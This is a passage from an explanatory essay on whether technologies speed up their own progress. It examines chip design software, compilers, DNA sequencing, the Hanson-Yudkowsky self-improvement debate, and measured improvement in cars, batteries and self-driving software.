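improvement rate = S · K / d

where K is the growth rate of ideas and S measures how much performance gains from a change in size. If S is 1 and ideas grow by 12% a year, the design with one connection per part improves by 6% a year and the design with five by 2%.

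Changing size improves some technologies much more than others. Making the features on a chip 10% smaller raises the number of calculations per second in a given volume by about 37%, because smaller circuits are faster and more of them fit. Making an engine 10% larger raises its power per unit of volume by 10% at most. So S is about 3 for chips and no more than 1 for engines.

Ideas can also run out. If an idea can't use the same basic principle twice, ten principles allow only 1,023 ideas, and growth follows an S-curve. In the simulation, science keeps supplying new principles, and technology provides the instruments that science needs. The stock of ideas grows by about 12% per period when new principles arrive often, and in bursts averaging 4% to 6% when they arrive rarely. This feedback loop is much like Kurzweil's, but it only prevents a slowdown and never pushes growth much above 12%.

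Basnet and Magee acknowledge that constant growth in the model depends on people trying more combinations every year, so research effort has to keep growing, as in Charles Jones's model of the economy. They cite the rising number of patents and engineers as evidence that it has. However, they compared the effect of size for only two technologies, and they say this is not a rigorous test.

The patent estimates support part of the argument. Software is the fastest-improving group, and programmers write it in separate modules so that they can change one without disturbing the others. Machines that carry power are harder to divide up, because their parts have to match each other, shed heat and often do several jobs to save weight. But connections between parts can't be the whole explanation, because some of the slowest-improving technologies are candles, handles and clothes hangers, which have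 hardly any parts to interfere with each other. Perhaps there is little left to improve in a clothes hanger, or few new ideas apply to it.

### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, thought complexity would slow science down as well. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves, he described a "complexity brake": the deeper scientists look into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. His main example was the brain, which he thought scientists would have to understand in detail before anyone could build software to match it. He also objected that Kurzweil's law is an extrapolation from past rates, not a law of physics, and could stop holding.

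Kurzweil answered the same month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than the finished brain, since the human genome holds only about 50 million bytes of information after compression and the brain repeats the same patterns many times. He also denied that software lags behind hardware. His example was a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution 1,000-fold, and better algorithms sped it up another 43,000-fold.

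Neither of Kurzweil's points shows that progress accelerates. A short genome can still produce something very hard to understand, just as a few rules produce all of chess. On the planning problem, algorithm performance doubled about once a year on average. This is an impressive case of software improving faster than hardware, but measurements at two dates can't show whether the rate increased.

Allen's example is weaker now too, because AI has since improved enormously without a detailed theory of the brain. His general point holds up better, and could explain why better tools so often produce a constant rate of improvement instead of a rising one. But it doesn't establish how strong the brake is, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the brake exactly cancelled the help from better tools in field after field. Growing research effort is a less surprising explanation for at least some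 of the constant rates.

### Where computing's speed-up came from

Computing is the best candidate for self-accelerating progress among these technologies, because its growth rate clearly rose during the twentieth century. Kurzweil's figures suggest that the rate kept rising after the 1940s, which would pass the first test, but the statistical evidence doesn't rule out a single jump.

The jump in the 1940s fails the third test, because computing's own products didn't cause it. Engineers had developed vacuum tubes for radio and telephones, with very little help from adding machines. The US Army paid for ENIAC, the electronic computer completed at the end of the war, and researchers at a telephone company invented the transistor. Engineers then began using computers to design better computers, so a rise in the growth rate since the 1950s would be a more plausible sign of a loop. But computer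 makers also had far more money and people by then, and none of these series separates the effect of those resources from the effect of a loop.

Progress could also accelerate itself through sales. If producing more of something makes it cheaper, as the learning curve implies, lower prices bring more sales, and those sales lower the price again. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared this explanation with a simple fall in cost over time and found that the two predict costs almost equally well. Both give the same cost curve when production grows exponentially. Data from the Second World War can help separate them, because governments ordered weapons for reasons that had little to do with price. Lafond and colleagues (2020) found that growing production experience accounted for roughly half of the fall in the cost of military goods,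 and a trend unrelated to production for the other half. The loop between sales and price may therefore be real, but most of the technologies studied have improved at a constant rate rather than a rising one.

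## Tools used to build better tools

Higher sales speed up a product's improvement indirectly, but in a few fields engineers use the product itself to make its successor. Lathes cut parts for new lathes, and engineers design chips on computers that run on older chips. Because these feedback loops are so direct, they are an obvious place to look for self-accelerating progress.

### Machine tools

Machine tools cut and shape metal. A lathe spins the workpiece against a blade, and a milling machine moves the workpiece past a spinning cutter. These machines have metal parts too, so toolmakers equip their workshops with their own products.

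A lathe with an uneven screw cuts uneven screws, so engineers needed a way to make a more accurate machine without copying the old one's errors. One way was to make the errors cancel. Nineteenth-century engineers produced flat surfaces by scraping three metal plates until each fitted the other two. Two plates can fit perfectly if one bulges and the other is hollow, but three can fit in every pairing only if all of them are flat. A workshop could therefore make a flat plate without one to copy, then use it to straighten the slides of a better lathe. The old lathe did the rough cutting, and the extra accuracy came from the scraping method and the workers' skill.

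In 1776 Matthew Boulton, James Watt's business partner, reported that a 50-inch-wide steam-engine cylinder bored on John Wilkinson's new machine was accurate everywhere to within the thickness of an old shilling, perhaps a twentieth of an inch. About eighty years later the toolmaker Joseph Whitworth said his workmen could work to a ten-thousandth of an inch. That is roughly a 500-fold improvement, or 8% a year. The comparison is crude because Whitworth's parts were much smaller than a steam cylinder, and two measurements can't show whether the rate of improvement rose.

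Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, connects the progress of American machine tools to the industries that bought them. Makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars each needed parts that existing machines couldn't produce well enough. A bicycle's ball bearings need hardened steel balls that are identical in size and almost perfectly round, and only grinding could make them. The solutions then spread to other industries. Bicycle makers shaped wheel hubs on new turret lathes, which hold several cutting tools at once, and locomotive builders later used the same lathes to make crankpins. Toolmakers could sell one industry's solution to the next because industries with little else in common cut metal in the same few ways, which Rosenberg calls technological convergence.

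Machine tools helped to make newer machine tools, but toolmakers also needed better steel, better measuring instruments and customers with difficult problems. After 1900, car makers alone bought 25% to 30% of the machine tool industry's output. Much of the toolmakers' money and many of their new problems therefore came from outside their industry.

Carlsson (1983), in *The Machine Tool Industry Problems and Prospects in an International Perspective*, calls the industry "tiny but crucial" because about half of manufacturing depended on its machines. The paper describes more than a century of evolutionary progress, which doesn't sound like acceleration, although this is a description rather than a measurement. Computer control of the cutter, one of the biggest changes in machine tools in the twentieth century, came from electronics, with early funding from the US Air Force.

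### Chips designed on computers

Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*, applies Rosenberg's analysis to computers and points out that customers in computing are more often people who build technology. This should strengthen the feedback loop, since some buyers of the best chips use them to develop the next ones.

Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and people drew its layout by hand. Today engineers write a description of what the chip should do, in a language much like a programming language. Software turns the description into a network of simple circuits, places each one, and routes the wires between them. Other programs simulate the chip to test whether signals arrive on time, and check that the layout matches the description and follows the factory's rules. Catching a mistake at this stage can save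 months, because correcting a finished chip means sending a new batch through the factory.

People couldn't do this work without computers. Someone who drew one transistor a minute, day and night, would need about 190,000 years to draw a chip with 100 billion of them.

But a factory still has to make the chip from the finished design. It prints patterns on silicon with light, and finer patterns generally need light of a shorter wavelength. The most advanced machines make extreme ultraviolet light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. Researchers began experimenting with such light for chipmaking in the 1980s, and factories started mass production with it around 2019. Faster computers helped engineers model the optics, but the engineers still had to build light sources, mirrors and light-sensitive chemicals, find out why these failed, and build them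 again. Even with a working process, an advanced chip takes around three months to pass through the factory. Ord expects this kind of minimum generation time to keep a loop from running away.

The result was the long, steady rise in transistor counts, which took a rapidly growing research effort to sustain. Design software probably kept the growth rate from falling much sooner, but didn't increase it.

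AI could strengthen the loop. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that had taken engineers months, and that its layouts were as good as theirs or better. Google used the system on the chips that run its AI. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested a reconstruction of the method and found it generally did worse than commercial software and simulated annealing, an optimisation technique from the 1980s. The Google team replied that the testers hadn't first trained the system on other chips, as the original method required, and had given it far less computing power.

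Those are serious objections to the test, but they don't establish the original claim, which depends partly on Google's private chip designs. The dispute also concerns only layout, which is one step in making a chip. Even with a perfect layout tool, engineers would still have to decide what the chip should do, check the design and get it made.

### Speeding up part of the work

Suppose a new tool makes 30% of the work on a design ten times faster. If the design used to take 100 days, the 30 days of affected work now take 3, and the other 70 are unchanged. The design now takes 73 days, so the overall speedup is 100/73, or about 1.37 times. Computer engineers call this calculation Amdahl's law.

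| Share of the work the tool speeds up | Overall gain if the tool is 10 times as fast | Overall gain if the tool is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Making the same tool faster helps less each time. If a tool doubles in speed each generation but speeds up only the same 30% of the work, the first doubling makes the whole job 18% faster, the next 10% and the one after that 5%. A feedback loop that depends on such a tool therefore dies out even if the problems get no harder.

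The gain is much larger when a tool spreads to new parts of the work. If a tool makes the steps it handles ten times faster, extending it from 30% to 60% of the job makes the whole process 59% faster, and extending it from 60% to 90% makes it a further 142% faster. A field could therefore accelerate for a while as its tools took over one step after another, even if the tools never got faster. The acceleration would end once they covered everything, because the whole job can't speed up by more than the tools speed up each step.

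The calculation assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, which often isn't true. Engineers with a tenfold faster simulator may run ten times as many simulations instead of finishing early, so the gain is a better chip. When a job would be impossible without the tool, such as designing a chip with 100 billion transistors, there is no time without the tool to compare with.

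### Compilers that compile themselves

Software depends much less on factories and materials, so a loop in which software tools help build better ones should be able to run faster. A compiler is a program that translates what programmers write into instructions a computer can execute. In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for the Lisp language in Lisp itself and had it translate its own code. Many compilers now translate their own code, and many also rearrange programs to make them run faster, so a compiler that does both can make itself run faster.

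*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 exchange of blog posts in which Yudkowsky uses the example of a compiler to show how a self-improvement loop can stop after one round. If a compiler makes programs 50% faster, it can compile itself and become 50% faster too. But a compiler mustn't change what a program does, so the new version translates every program exactly as the old one did, only faster, and compiling itself again changes nothing.

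Yudkowsky also considers a compiler that runs out of time before trying every possible improvement. Making this compiler faster lets it try more of them. If it first finds a 20% speed-up, the faster version brings the total to 24%, the next to 24.8%, and the total never exceeds 25%. Each gain produces another only a fifth as large, so the feedback is far too weak to sustain itself.

Compilers as a whole have also improved slowly. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated, half in jest, that better compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years, or about 4% a year.

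That figure leaves out the more valuable contribution of compilers, which is letting people write programs in languages they find easier to use. Better languages make it easier to write the next compiler and almost everything else. But this loop still depends on programmers, who have to work out what the program should do. Yudkowsky's other example, a 1980s program called EURISKO, could modify itself. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, gave it rules for solving problems and rules for changing its rules, including the ones that made the changes. It won a tournament of a space war game, but it ran out of useful changes, even though Lenat helped by discarding bad rules. The ability to modify itself wasn't enough, because progress also depended on good ideas about what to modify.

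### DNA sequencing

DNA sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical letters in DNA, has improved faster than almost any other technology. The US National Human Genome Research Institute published the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at the centres it funded from 2001 to 2022.

| Period | Cost per genome | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 35% |
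| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 82% |
| October 2011 to October 2015 | $7,700 to $1,250 | 37% |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,250 to $525 | 12% |

For comparison, a cost that halves every two years, as in Moore's law, falls by 29% a year. The cost of sequencing was already falling faster than that before 2007. It then fell more than 900-fold in four years, but by the end of the series it was falling much more slowly than 29% a year.

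In January 2008, the centres switched from Sanger sequencing, in which each thin glass tube handles one fragment of DNA at a time, to machines that read millions to more than a billion fragments at once (*Exome/Genome Sequencing in Undiagnosed Syndromes*). Because of this change of method, a chart that stopped in 2011 would have looked like strong evidence of acceleration. *Sorry you asked?*, a study of gene patents, calls the change a "powerful technological shock".

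Sequencing did contribute something to its own progress. When a machine reads DNA in short fragments, scientists have to piece them together, which is much easier with a finished genome to compare them with. The Human Genome Project had supplied one by 2003, using the old method. Since 2008, NHGRI has calculated its figures assuming that scientists have this reference genome. Without it, they would have to read each stretch of DNA more times, which would cost more. The first genome therefore made every later one cheaper, but this gain came only once, since a second reference adds far less than the first.

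Much of the rest came from other fields. The new machines needed better chemistry, cameras and lasers, and computers fast enough to assemble the DNA fragments. *The Essentials of Multiomics* credits advances in analytics and computing power. The loop in computing may have sped up sequencing, but this isn't evidence that sequencing sped itself up.

NHGRI's series also leaves out the cost of developing the technology, so it can't show whether research productivity rose. The curve would look the same whether it came from a burst of spending on new machines or of good ideas.

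Prices have kept falling since the series ended, though companies' advertised prices aren't comparable with NHGRI's full production costs. In 2022 the company Ultima Genomics announced a $100 genome. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The $100 genome* (2023), the company replaced an expensive glass component with a silicon wafer and used machine learning to interpret the images, two more technologies borrowed from computing. In October 2026, Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome. Its advertised price thus fell by about 12% a year, the same as the average at the end of NHGRI's series. Interpreting a patient's genome and providing genetic counselling often costs several thousand dollars, so cheaper sequencing now makes little difference to the total bill.

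### Engelbart and the 2008 debate

In the 2008 exchange, Robin Hanson asks whether a small group could ever pull far ahead of everyone else by using tools to improve other tools. If tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A, the three form a cycle. When the cycle is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the tools can improve unusually fast. Hanson says these bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He then imagines a company called UberTool that keeps its improved tools to itself, uses them to build still better ones, and plans to get far enough ahead to dominate most industries. He asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

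A real example is Douglas Engelbart's 1962 proposal to use computers to make people better at solving problems. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2015) reproduces a passage in which Engelbart describes a whole way of working, with new concepts, notation, methods and machines, rather than "isolated clever tricks". Engelbart planned for his team to build such tools and use them to build better ones. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents.

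Yet as far as Hanson can tell, their tools didn't make Engelbart's team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson thinks that seeing a modern computer would hardly have helped them, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ideas. The history of machine tools supports this view. Thomson, in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, finds that many types of firm invented and sold them.

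Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's tools left the human brain as it was. A mouse that raised its user's IQ by one point with every click would have had a different effect. Suppose Engelbart expected word processing to make writers 20% more productive but overestimated tenfold how much of their mental effort went into dealing with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, because writers spend most of their effort thinking of good sentences and arguments. Engelbart's team also depended on progress elsewhere. If a group creates 1% of the progress it uses, making the group 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%.

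Yudkowsky compares a feedback loop to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. At k = 0.9994, one fission leads to about 1,700 in total and then the reaction dies out. At k = 1.0006, the value Fermi reached, the reaction keeps growing. The reactor's intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, an increase of about 16,000-fold. A tiny change in the strength of a loop can therefore determine whether it dies out or keeps growing. Yudkowsky thinks that earlier tools had a k far below 1.

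But doubling every two minutes is exponential growth, which doesn't accelerate in the sense used here. For the percentage rate to rise, k would have to increase as the process went on, or each round would have to take less time. Yudkowsky recognises that self-improvement wouldn't be as regular as a reactor, because a program can't make the same improvement twice. In a later report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he identifies the returns on reinvesting mental effort as the key issue.

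Hanson doesn't see why only changes to the mind should count as recursive. Many earlier innovations let people deliberately improve something they previously had to accept as it was. Each one created more ways to improve everything else, but growth rates rarely changed.

Engelbart's case is weak evidence for either side, because his team lost its funding and we can't know what its tools would have achieved with ten more years. His ideas also spread to the whole computer industry, so even a strong loop would not have given his team a lead. Yudkowsky's explanation fits the failure, but he chose his percentages to illustrate the argument and didn't measure them. The unchanged human brain also can't explain why progress speeds up and slows down, as it did when sequencing became 900 times cheaper in four years and then only about 12% cheaper a year.

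### A whole economy of tools

Ramez Naam and Magnus Vinding would say that people in this debate look for the feedback loop in too small a system. Naam describes large groups of people working with computers as intelligences that already exceed any individual. Vinding adds that engineers in almost every field rely on calculations no person could perform. Superhuman abilities therefore already help to build better machines, yet no intelligence explosion has followed. In his view, whether intelligence can explode is really a question about the growth of the whole economy.

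The feedback loops in chips and sequencing also depend on other industries. A chip factory needs lasers, mirrors and pure chemicals from many suppliers, and sequencing companies adopted wafers and image software from computing. Almost any industry can therefore help or delay progress in these two fields.

This explains why no toolmaker has pulled far ahead of the rest of the world, but it doesn't rule out acceleration in the economy as a whole. A feedback loop that runs through many industries takes longer to complete than one inside a single company, but may still be strong. Vinding accepts that the world economy's growth rate has risen sharply in the past, though he doubts it will do so again.

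A long list of necessary inputs also doesn't show which of them holds progress back. Human thinking is an input in every one of these industries, so a machine that could replace it would speed up many parts of the loop at once. How much that would help depends on how much of the work is thinking rather than building factories and waiting for experiments.

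## How much cars have improved, and how fast

Car makers bought machine tools and used them to make cars cheaper. Ford's Model T, on sale from 1908 to 1927, is the best-known case.

| Year | Price of the touring car | Cars sold in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | $950 | 12,292 |
| 1912 | $600 | 78,611 |
| 1916 | $360 | 577,036 |
| 1925 | about $290 | about 1.9 million |

The figures up to 1916 come from the historian David Hounshell's *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984). Adjusted for inflation, the price fell by about 15% a year from 1909 to 1916 and by about 7% a year from 1916 to 1925.

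In a 1974 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne found that the Model T's inflation-adjusted price fell by about 15% each time the total number built doubled. Baudin (2011), in *learning or experience curves*, recalls a similar analysis by the consultant Bruce Henderson, in which the prices from 1908 to 1927 formed a straight line when plotted against total output on logarithmic scales.

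A learning curve like this gives fast progress only while total output is growing by a large percentage each year. From 1909 to 1913 it roughly doubled every year, which implies a 15% price cut every year. By the time Ford had built ten million cars and was adding two million a year, the same curve implied a price cut of only about 4% a year. Baudin says people in the car industry now rarely mention such curves, while electronics firms, whose products have much shorter lives, still plan with them.

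The loop between sales and price was also at work here, but it was too weak to make the price fall at a rising rate. If cost falls 15% with each doubling of total output, it is proportional to total output to the power −0.23. The loop would then accelerate only if yearly sales rose more than 19-fold each time the price halved. From 1909 to 1916 they rose about tenfold per halving, and higher incomes and better roads probably brought some of those sales.

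Frank Andress had presented the learning curve as a production tool in 1954, according to AcaWiki's *Limits of the learning curve*. Abernathy and Wayne pointed out its drawback, which is that the methods that made Ford's Model T cheap also made a new car harder to introduce. Ford kept one basic design, filled its factories with machines that could make only that design, and produced its own steel and glass. When buyers began to prefer closed, more comfortable cars, General Motors could offer them and Ford couldn't easily follow. Ford stopped making the Model T in May 1927 and didn't launch its successor, the Model A, until December.

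### Prices after allowing for quality

The Model T changed little, so its price is a reasonable guide to progress in making it. Most other cars changed every year, so a higher price might only mean a better car. Economists adjust for this with the hedonic method, which estimates how much of a car's price goes with each of its features. Suppose that among the cars on sale in one year, an extra 10 horsepower goes with an extra $100. If a $1,000 car gains 10 horsepower the next year and still costs $1,000, its quality-adjusted price has fallen by about 10%.

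Raff and Trajtenberg (1996), in *Quality-Adjusted Prices for the American Automobile Industry*, applied the method to more than 11,000 listings of new cars from 1906 to 1940, with data on about forty features. The average price fell from $52,640 to $16,565 in 1993 dollars, or 3.3% a year. Quality-adjusted prices fell 5% a year on average, and faster in the first eight to twelve years. They attribute 60% of the quality-adjusted decline to better manufacturing and 40% to better cars.

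In 1906 US output per person was $336, and no new car cost that little. By 1940 output per person was $754, and 59 models cost that much or less.

Car prices fell in bursts. From 1914 to 1918 the average price dropped from over $44,000 to $25,000 in 1993 dollars, about 13% a year. From 1918 to 1940 it fell by less than 2% a year. Ford began mass production at the end of 1913, but its own price cuts had little direct effect on this average, because Ford offered very few models and the average gives every model equal weight, however many people bought it. Cars also got smaller between 1914 and 1918, so part of the drop reflects a shift to cheaper kinds of car rather than cheaper ways of making the same car.

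The estimates are least reliable for the years when measured progress was fastest, because the car changed most abruptly in those years and the hedonic method works worst when technology changes abruptly.

For later decades, economists have relied heavily on Zvi Griliches, who made the method standard in 1961. Gordon (1990), in *New and Used Automobiles*, mentions a suggestion that one could piece together a price index up to 1971 from Griliches's papers alone. Raff and Trajtenberg joined their own series to Gordon's postwar one and found that most of the real change between 1906 and 1982, and so most of the improvement in cars on this measure, had happened by 1940.

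### Power, weight and fuel economy

Since 1975, the US Environmental Protection Agency has collected data on every new model of car and light truck sold in the country. The averages in its latest trends report, EPA (2026), give these yearly rates.

| | 1975 | 1980 | 2005 | 2024 | Per year, 1975–80 | Per year, 1980–2005 | Per year, 2005–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per gallon | 13.1 | 19.2 | 19.9 | 27.2 | +7.9% | +0.1% | +1.7% |
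| Horsepower | 137 | 104 | 209 | 258 | −5.4% | +2.8% | +1.1% |
| Weight (pounds) | 4,060 | 3,228 | 4,059 | 4,354 | −4.5% | +0.9% | +0.4% |
| Seconds from 0 to 60 mph | – | 15.6 | 9.0 | 7.5 | – | −2.2% | −1.0% |

In the late 1970s, expensive fuel and new fuel-economy standards led manufacturers to make lighter, less powerful cars. For the next 25 years, fuel economy barely changed while power doubled. Since then, fuel economy, power and weight have all risen.

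Buyers also switched to different kinds of vehicle. Sedans and station wagons fell from more than 80% of production in 1975 to less than 25% in 2024, while sport utility vehicles rose from almost nothing to 60%. The average fuel economy of sedans and wagons rose from 13.5 to 33.5 miles per gallon, or 1.9% a year, but the average for all vehicles rose only 1.5% a year.

Electric cars and plug-in hybrids account for much of the recent gain. Without them, average fuel economy in 2024 would have been 1.7 miles per gallon lower. Seven of the largest manufacturers improved their average between 2019 and 2024, but it would have fallen without these vehicles.

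The power that a petrol engine produces for its size has grown linearly, by about 0.02 horsepower per cubic inch every year for fifty years, and EPA sees no sign of a slowdown. Fuel injection, extra valves, computer control and turbochargers all arrived during this period. Together they kept the yearly gain constant, but the percentage gain fell from about 4% in 1975, when the average was a little under 0.5 horsepower per cubic inch, to less than 1.5% now.

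### Where the fuel savings went

Fuel economy barely moved between 1980 and 2005, but engineers didn't stop making progress. Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, estimated how far fuel economy could have risen if cars had kept their 1980 weight and power. He used data on nearly all car and light-truck models sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006, about 27,000 entries in all, and fitted an equation of this form:

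ln(miles per gallon) = T + a · ln(weight) + b · ln(horsepower) + c · ln(torque) + other features

Torque is the engine's turning force. The other features include diesel engines and manual gearboxes. T takes a different value each year, and its rise since 1980 measures how much further a vehicle of the same weight and power could travel on a gallon.

Knittel found that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60%, or 1.8% a year. It actually rose by 15%, or 0.5% a year.

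His estimates also show that added weight and power account for most of the difference. For cars, a 10% cut in weight goes with about 4% better fuel economy, and a 10% cut in horsepower with about 2.6%. MIT News reports that between 1980 and 2006 the average vehicle became 26% heavier and 107% more powerful. If the estimates for cars apply to all vehicles, the extra weight lowered fuel economy by about 9% and the extra power by about 17%. Together they reduce a potential gain of 60% to about 20%, close to the actual gain. Light trucks also rose from roughly a fifth of sales to about half, which probably explains some of the remaining gap.

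Car technology therefore appears to have nearly stagnated when measured by fuel economy alone, but to have advanced quickly when measured by horsepower alone. Knittel's measure combines the two and can show whether the underlying progress sped up.

| Yearly gain at constant weight and power | Cars | Light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1985 | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 1985–1990 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 1990–1995 | 2.0% | 1.3% |
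| 1995–2000 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 2000–2006 | 1.5% | 2.1% |

Progress was fastest at the beginning, when fuel was expensive and the government was tightening its standards. Over the whole period, cars improved faster when petrol prices were higher and when standards rose more. This correlation, based on only 26 yearly observations, doesn't prove causation, but studies of air conditioners and energy patents found a similar pattern. Progress slowed when fuel got cheaper, even though engineers still had the same accumulated knowledge and had better computers.

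Some of the gain Knittel measured may have come from manufacturers spending more per vehicle on fuel-saving parts, rather than from research. He tested for this in several ways and concluded that the effect was probably small.

### Deaths per mile

In 1921 about 24 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. The rate was 5.5 in 1966 and 1.1 in 2014, according to government statistics. It fell by 3.2% a year from 1921 to 1966 and by 3.3% a year from 1966 to 2014, although federal safety standards, airbags and widespread seat belt use all came in the later period. The rate has not improved since, and was about 1.2 in 2024.

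Safer vehicles caused some of the long decline in deaths per mile. Charles Kahane of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in 2015 that safety technology had cut the risk of death for people in cars and light trucks by 56% compared with vehicles of the late 1950s. Deaths per mile fell by about 77% between 1960 and 2012. Cutting a risk by 56% and then halving what remains reduces it by 78% in total, so vehicles account for slightly more than half of the proportional fall. Better roads, less drunk driving, faster medical care and other changes account for the rest.

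This split is rough, because the death rate also includes pedestrians and motorcyclists. Kahane attributes more than half of the lives saved to seat belts, which help only people who wear them, so even the vehicle's share depends partly on laws and habits.

### Batteries

The battery, an electric car's most expensive part, has improved much faster than the petrol engine. According to the research firm BloombergNEF, the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack, adjusted for inflation, fell from about $800 per kilowatt-hour in 2013 to about $190 in 2019 and $108 in 2025. The price fell by about 21% a year in the first six years and 9% a year in the next six.

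Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik found in 2021 that the price of lithium-ion cells fell by about 20% with each doubling of the total amount sold, a steeper learning curve than the Model T's. Even so, lower prices would raise sales enough to make prices fall faster only if yearly sales rose nearly ninefold each time the price halved.

Much of the demand for lithium-ion batteries also came from outside the car industry. Makers of camcorders, phones and laptops bought them for years before car makers bought many, and governments later subsidised electric cars. Batteries became cheaper as production grew to meet this demand, but improvements in cars didn't create it.

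The driving range of electric cars has also improved more slowly in recent years. STLE, a society of lubrication engineers, puts the average range of a new electric car in the United States at 305 miles in 2022, more than four times the 2011 figure, or growth of about 13% a year. STLE's *Automotive trends* reports that range roughly doubled between 2014 and 2024, or about 7% a year. Some of the gain came from larger batteries, which make the car heavier, much as manufacturers earlier used better engines to move bigger cars.

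### Self-driving systems

The fastest measured progress in cars is in the software that drives them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares AI progress across several kinds of task. For most of them, METR used its time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. For driving, it used the time between failures of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system that needed a human driver ready to take over.

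| Task | Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's driving system | about 20 months | 52% |
| Software tasks, 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 264% |
| Mathematics contest problems | about 3 months | 1,500% |

A rate of 52% a year is more than ten times the fastest rate at which petrol engines have gained power for their size since 1975, but it was the slowest in METR's comparison. METR warns that each individual result is noisy. It also expects its standard tests to be easier than real work, since researchers choose tasks that are convenient to run and score. Tesla's system was driving on real roads, so its slower rate may partly reflect that difference.

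METR (2026) later enlarged its set of software tasks and still found that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubled every 196 days over the full period. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in 2026, describes the trends in other fields as similar exponentials at different levels. But their rates differ too. At these rates, the length of software tasks would grow about 600-fold in five years, while the driving system's time between failures would grow only eightfold.

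More recent evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, which runs taxis with no one at the wheel. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week, which shows how widely people use the system. Its safety figures are a more direct measure of how well the cars drive. Across 127 million miles up to September 2025, Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This is impressive, although the company did the comparison itself and chose where its cars operate.

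### Does driving data create a loop?

Self-driving cars record what happens on the road, and engineers train the next version of the software on those recordings. Better software attracts more users, who produce more data. This seems a better candidate for self-accelerating progress than anything else in a car, because the product directly supplies data used to improve it.

The strength of the loop depends on how much extra data helps. Waymo researchers reported in 2025 that their models for predicting traffic improved with training compute by a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing power cuts errors by about the same percentage. Suppose data works in a similar way, and quadrupling it doubles the distance between failures. The loop would then accelerate only if each doubling of that distance more than quadrupled the miles driven per year. If it only doubled them, the cars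 would improve every year, but at a falling percentage rate.

Failures also become harder to find as the software improves. A car that fails once every 1,000 miles provides about 1,000 failures to learn from in a million miles. After a hundredfold improvement, it provides ten, and the company would need to drive a hundred times as far to collect as many failures as before.

Engineers can get around this problem by searching recordings of human driving for rare situations, or by creating them in simulation, where they can repeat dangerous crossings many times without hurting anyone. But simulation depends on computing power and on how well engineers can model other road users. If simulation became the main source of training data, the loop would depend less on cars on the road and more on computing.

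A company can also increase its data quickly for a while by putting more cars on the road. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so today's robotaxi fleets could grow enormously before they ran out of driving to record. Progress could temporarily accelerate if better software increased sales enough. METR's data are consistent with growth slightly faster than exponential but don't establish it.

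### Did any of the rates keep rising?

Most measures of the car fail the first test because their percentage rates of improvement have been constant or falling. The clearest exception is fuel economy, whose growth rose from 0.1% a year between 1980 and 2005 to 1.7% a year afterwards. Some of that increase came from engineers using more of their progress to improve fuel economy and less to add power. Applying Knittel's estimates for cars to EPA's averages suggests that, at constant weight and power, fuel economy would have grown by roughly 4.4% a year from 1975 to 1980, 1.3% from 1980 to 2005 and 2.1% since then. Without electric cars and plug-in hybrids, the last figure would be about 1.7%. Growth therefore picked up modestly after 2005, but it is still less than half the rate of the late 1970s.

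Knittel's figures show another rise for light trucks, from 1.3% a year in the early 1990s to 2.1% in the early 2000s. The rise lasted about a decade, and the rate stayed below that of the early 1980s. There may also have been some acceleration during the years of falling car prices before 1918, but bursts separated by a period of rising prices aren't a sustained increase.

The newest technologies do worst on the second test, which allows for extra people and money. Waymo raised $16 billion in one funding round in February 2026, mostly from investors rather than taxi fares. Tesla's driving system benefited from faster chips and from methods AI researchers had developed for other purposes, including the neural network that replaced much of its hand-written driving code in 2024. Some of the 52% a year therefore reflects outside help.

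## How roads, fuel and rules limit what a better car can do

Even if a car improved at a rising rate, its owner might not get to work much sooner, because the journey also depends on the car's complements, the things it needs to be useful, such as roads and traffic rules. People who doubt that AI could set off runaway progress can use the car to argue that however good a machine gets, the things around it limit how much its users gain.

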